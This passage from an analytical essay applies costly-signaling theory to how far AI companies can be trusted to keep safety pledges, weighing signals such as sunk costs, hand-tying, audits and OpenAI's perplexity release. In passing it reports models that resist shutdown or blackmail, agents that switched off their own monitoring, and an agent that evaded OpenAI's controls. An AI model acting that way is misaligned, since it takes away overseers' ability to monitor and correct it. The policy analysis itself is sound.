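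In the two-lab game at L = 25, a lab keeps its pledge only if it is more than 70% sure that the other lab will too. If it starts out 50% sure, the act would raise its confidence above that threshold, but the statement would not.

When a company delays a product, its statement about the delay adds almost no evidence that it will keep its commitment, because companies that delay products nearly always issue one. Treating the delay and the statement as independent signals would give 84% confidence, which is too high because it counts much of the same evidence twice.

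### Paying now, or paying for a breach

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), by the political scientist James Fearon, distinguishes two ways a government can make its word believable. It can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whether or not the government keeps its word. Or it can tie its hands by making a commitment so publicly that its voters will punish it for backing down. An AI company sinks costs when it delays a product, and ties its hands when it agrees in advance to a fine for releasing one too early.

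In 2000, Andrew Kydd modeled how a state that others distrust can reassure them. It can make a concession that leaves it somewhat exposed, large enough that a state planning to exploit its rival would not risk it but small enough that a sincere state would. This works only if sincere states are more willing than insincere ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Kydd applied the model to Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would unilaterally cut its forces by 500,000 troops. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts.

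The two-lab game shows how large such a concession must be. Suppose one lab has L = 10 and intends to break its pledge, while another has L = 40 and will keep its pledge if its rival does. Each faces a rival that will keep its own pledge only if it believes the lab. Being believed raises the first lab's payoff from 2.8 to 6.3, a gain of 3.5, and the second lab's from −3.8 to 4.2, a gain of 8. A concession that lowers a lab's payoff by between 3.5 and 8 is therefore worth making only for the second lab, whose promise is sincere. Both labs would make a concession that lowered their payoff by 1, so the rival would learn nothing from it.

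Labs stop preferring to break their commitments at L = 20, where the gain is 4 for either kind of lab. A sacrifice of 4 would therefore separate all the labs that would keep their commitments from those that would not, but it is 80% of what a lab earns in a round when the two labs split the market. By this measure, most of what companies offer as proof of good faith is far too small a sacrifice.

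An honest lab loses less by tying its hands than by sinking costs. The lab with L = 10 gains only 1.5 by breaking its pledge while its rival keeps its own, so a guaranteed penalty slightly above 1.5 removes the temptation, and a lab that keeps its word never incurs it. Fearon similarly found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does. Tying its hands is also risky for a lab, because if its rival races ahead, the lab must either fall behind or take the penalty.

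A penalty for breaking a promise also stays effective for longer than a sunk cost. A sunk cost shows what a company wants today, but leaves it as free to break its word as before. A penalty still deters the company after its leaders or its fears have changed. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying this difference between a signal and a commitment.

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* applied this theory to AI in 2023. Its authors, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They list four kinds of costly signal:

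| Mechanism | When the sender pays | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it goes back on its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, for good | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, over time | Continuing verification, or accounts of how data centres use their chips |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to earn it back through later conduct | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

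Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* developed the last two and tested all four in experiments. Each made people more credible when the costs were high, but reducible costs also worked when the costs were low. If this holds for companies, it is encouraging, because work on interpretable models ends up costing an honest developer less than it first appears to.

The CSET team's examples show how one signal can weaken another. In 2022 Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product, which the team read as a willingness to give up an early lead to avoid a rush. OpenAI published a detailed account of GPT-4's risks, but the team thought this was a less effective signal because the launch of ChatGPT a few months earlier had set off such a rush. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman reportedly objected to the comparison.

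### Nine signals, and how to fake them

No study has yet shown that signals like those below predict whether AI companies keep their promises. Researchers would have to record the signals when each promise was made and then wait to see whether it was kept. Even then, with nine signals and perhaps twenty companies, some signals would appear predictive by chance. The assessments here rest on theory and single cases.

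| Signal | Why it should cost a breaker more | Easiest way to fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific wording and a date | Outsiders can show the breach | Promise what is already done, or revise the text in time |
| Money or staff assigned | They are unavailable for the race | Relabel existing work as safety work |
| Publication rights given up | Outsiders may publish what it hides | Narrow the questions, or redact widely |
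| A named person who can stop a release | That person may use the power | Appoint someone who depends on the chief executive |
| Legal exposure accepted | Courts or regulators can penalise it | Disclaim the promise wherever it would bind |
| Protection for staff who report breaches | Hidden breaches come out sooner | Send complaints to the managers concerned |
| Support for binding rules | The rules would apply to it too | Back a bill that cannot pass |
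| Disclosure of unfavourable results | Rivals and critics can use them | Confess to faults that advertise the product |
| Restraint when a rival moves ahead | It loses customers | Hold back a model that wasn't ready |

Precise wording mainly helps whoever checks the promise later. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, its fourth level of safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the current policy lacked the detailed warning tests included in the original promise. Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated, pointed to an October 2024 revision, and said that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Its main list of policy versions did not flag the change, but a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed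 it. The reporter could establish all of this because the 2023 policy specified what Anthropic would do and by when.

Nobody could check whether Anthropic had kept a promise it never wrote down. In the forum discussion *Anthropic AI made the right call*, participants recall that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, said Amodei had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier". One adds that senior staff had privately given a similar impression, though nobody had quotes. The participants could not settle whether Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, had advanced the frontier meaningfully or only slightly, and honest people could disagree about that indefinitely.

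Money is a weaker signal than it looks, because the leading companies have so much of it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz), which analyzes the company's filing for its share sale, reports that Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Spending $50 million on evaluators would use about 0.04% of that. Anthropic did not disclose in the filing how much it spends on safety research. Computing power is scarcer. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. That figure is more useful than a budget, but Anthropic chose the week and decided what counted as safety work. It would be hard to fake if an outside auditor reported it every quarter.

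Giving up control over publication is a better signal because the company has to do it before it knows what outsiders will find. For example, Anthropic gave up more control in its terms with METR than OpenAI did with Transluce. Another signal is that outsiders have already published something the company would have preferred to hide, as METR did in its November study of Anthropic, despite the redactions.

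One signal is a person who has the power to stop a release and whom nobody can easily remove or overrule. Kolter's committee at OpenAI has twice asked for a delay and got it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust will elect a majority of the board, but Mowshowitz explains that the founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. The founders may care more about safety than any trustee would, but in that case the safeguard is their character, and the trust adds little.

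### What companies put where courts can read it

A company's prospectus, the document it gives investors before selling shares, is a good place to test its promises because investors can sue over false statements in it. Wang and Soni found that Anthropic devoted roughly 80 of the 261 main pages in its prospectus to risks, while SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted about 38 of 277. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned of models that resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, and of lawsuits over harm its models cause.

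These warnings probably lower Anthropic's legal exposure, even though they sound like damaging admissions. Investors whom the company warned about a disaster will find it harder to claim that it misled them. A promise would increase the exposure, and the filing is much more cautious about promises than Amodei's essay. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Anthropic states in the filing that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Wang and Soni quote a passage that calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier.

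In October, Anthropic had not bound itself to slow down, but it paused in November. The lack of a binding commitment did not mean the company would keep going. A company's refusal to accept legal exposure is weak evidence of bad faith, because lawyers advise honest companies to refuse it too.

Protecting staff who report breaches makes it more likely that somebody notices one. Vox reported in May 2024 that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they made a lasting promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then released former staff from those agreements. While such terms are in force, a lack of reported breaches is poor evidence that there are none. SB 53 already forbids large developers from punishing certain staff who report catastrophic risks, so a company reveals nothing about its intentions by merely obeying it. It would reveal more by protecting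 all staff and contractors and having an outsider receive their reports.

Supporting regulation in general commits a company to little until there is a bill. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most powerful models, but in August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on their developers. OpenAI argued that such rules belonged at the federal level. That position is respectable, but it is also convenient while no federal law is close. A company's support for a specific bill is stronger evidence, though it also matters which amendments the company asked for.

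### Signals that pay for themselves

Anthropic told investors that it expects the market to reward responsible companies, Wang and Soni report. If so, many displays of responsibility are profitable, and a company with no intention of keeping its word would make them too. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at a research group critical of the industry, said the company was giving up a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

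Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview is harder to interpret. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on the model's abilities and risks, and withheld the model from the public because of its skill at cyberattacks. This cost Anthropic sales, but reporting that a model is too powerful to release also advertises the company that built it.

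A company's admission that its own controls failed is more informative, because it impresses nobody. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critic's newsletter, says that an unauthorised group got into Mythos through a contractor's access on the day of the announcement. A company that publishes such an episode before a journalist finds it accepts harm to its reputation that it might have avoided. OpenAI's disclosure that its agents could switch off their own monitoring is an admission of this kind, though a company already under investigation has less choice about what to admit.

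Conduct under competition should be the best of the nine signals, because competition creates a real temptation to break the pledge. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra after it could not rule out that the model had reached a critical level of danger. Anthropic did not follow at once. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had suspended some risky training for several weeks. Its public position had made it look less cautious than it was, the reverse of the usual problem.

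OpenAI faced a clearer test in September. Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz judged clearly the best model then on sale. Within days, OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, which might have competed with it. A company that cared only about its market position would probably not have abandoned the model that week. However, an agent had just evaded OpenAI's controls, so releasing the model might have led to another public failure.

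Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would pause only if competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same. If Anthropic holds to that condition, rivals can find out whether it would keep its promise only by pausing themselves, and nobody has offered them a way to verify a pause.

### OpenAI's figures on its own progress

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published perplexity figures that it hopes will become a common yardstick. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports each model's log-perplexity after its initial training on text. Log-perplexity falls as prediction improves. On a sample of the company's own code, it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among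 2.7 equally likely continuations, and those of the latest of the three models were as uncertain as a choice among 2.1.

Pachocki expects more new abilities to emerge between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. He proposes shared limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone.

OpenAI gave up some competitive advantage by releasing its internal pretraining metrics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes such figures as closely guarded trade secrets, and Pachocki concedes that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Mowshowitz, who had just criticised OpenAI's terms for evaluators, called the release an excellent sign. But *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos*, from the Spanish technology site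 Xataka, suggests that OpenAI may also have wanted to stay in the news and become the reference that competitors must follow. The released curve also shows progress speeding up, which could appeal to investors.

In Fearon's terms, the release is a sunk cost. OpenAI cannot take the numbers back, but it loses nothing if its next model reaches 0.69. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays Reuters' observation that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. The release is fairly good evidence that OpenAI wants to negotiate limits, but much weaker evidence that it would keep them.

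A limit on perplexity alone could have allowed all the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz points out that the two models had about the same perplexity, although they were almost three years apart, because most of the improvement came from later stages of training. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and wants to use other measurements alongside perplexity.

Microsoft then published a score of 0.819 for its own model. Because Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test data and splits text in the same way, the two companies' scores are directly comparable. Anthropic had not published a score by late November, and Mowshowitz urged it to. He acknowledged that securities law might prevent this until 14 December, when the restrictions after Anthropic's share sale were due to end. Anthropic's silence before that date is therefore poor evidence of its intentions, though it would be better evidence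 if it lasted into January.

### An auditor by December, and a slower frontier

The six signatories of the White House Accord have committed to engage an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The best starting point for predicting whether they will do so is their record on a similar deadline, for the safety frameworks due after the Seoul summit. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta published theirs on time, xAI published only a draft, and Nvidia was not among the original Seoul signatories.

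The wording makes the promise more likely to be kept, because a missing auditor would be easy to notice. Hiring one costs these companies almost nothing, so they have little reason to break the promise. Most of the other signals are absent. The Accord has no penalty, names nobody who must resign if a company misses the date, and does not require the auditor to publish. A reader might reasonably be 90% sure that OpenAI and Anthropic, which already work with outside assessors, will hire an auditor, 80% sure that Google and Meta will, and little more than 50% sure that xAI will. Nvidia has no comparable record. These estimates are judgements, and they cover only whether an auditor will exist, because hardly any of the signals help predict whether that auditor will be allowed to find fault.

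Altman agreed in September that "we need to pace the frontier," but this is too vague to check without first deciding what would count as keeping it. One fair reading is that OpenAI will hold back a stronger model when its safeguards are not ready, even while a rival leads the market.

Suppose two readers start with even odds that OpenAI will keep its word. They agree that a company that will break its word is twice as likely to set narrow terms for evaluators, as OpenAI did, so they halve the odds. They disagree about how much weight to give OpenAI's decision to abandon GPT-6.1 Astra. The first thinks a company that meant to keep its word was three times as likely to abandon the model as one that did not. The second thinks it was only one and a half times as likely, because even a cynical company might have abandoned the model after so many accidents. The first reader ends up with odds of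 1.5, or a 60% chance that OpenAI will keep its word, and the second with odds of 0.75, or 43%.

More facts about September would not lead the two readers to agree unless they revealed why OpenAI gave the model up. A better test would be a month in which Anthropic or Google leads, OpenAI has a stronger model nearly ready, and none of OpenAI's agents has recently broken into anything. Until then, a rival has to act on its own estimate. In the two-lab game at L = 30, a lab needs to be more than 50% sure that the other will keep its pledge, so a rival would keep its own pledge if it agreed with the more hopeful reader and break it if it agreed with the other.
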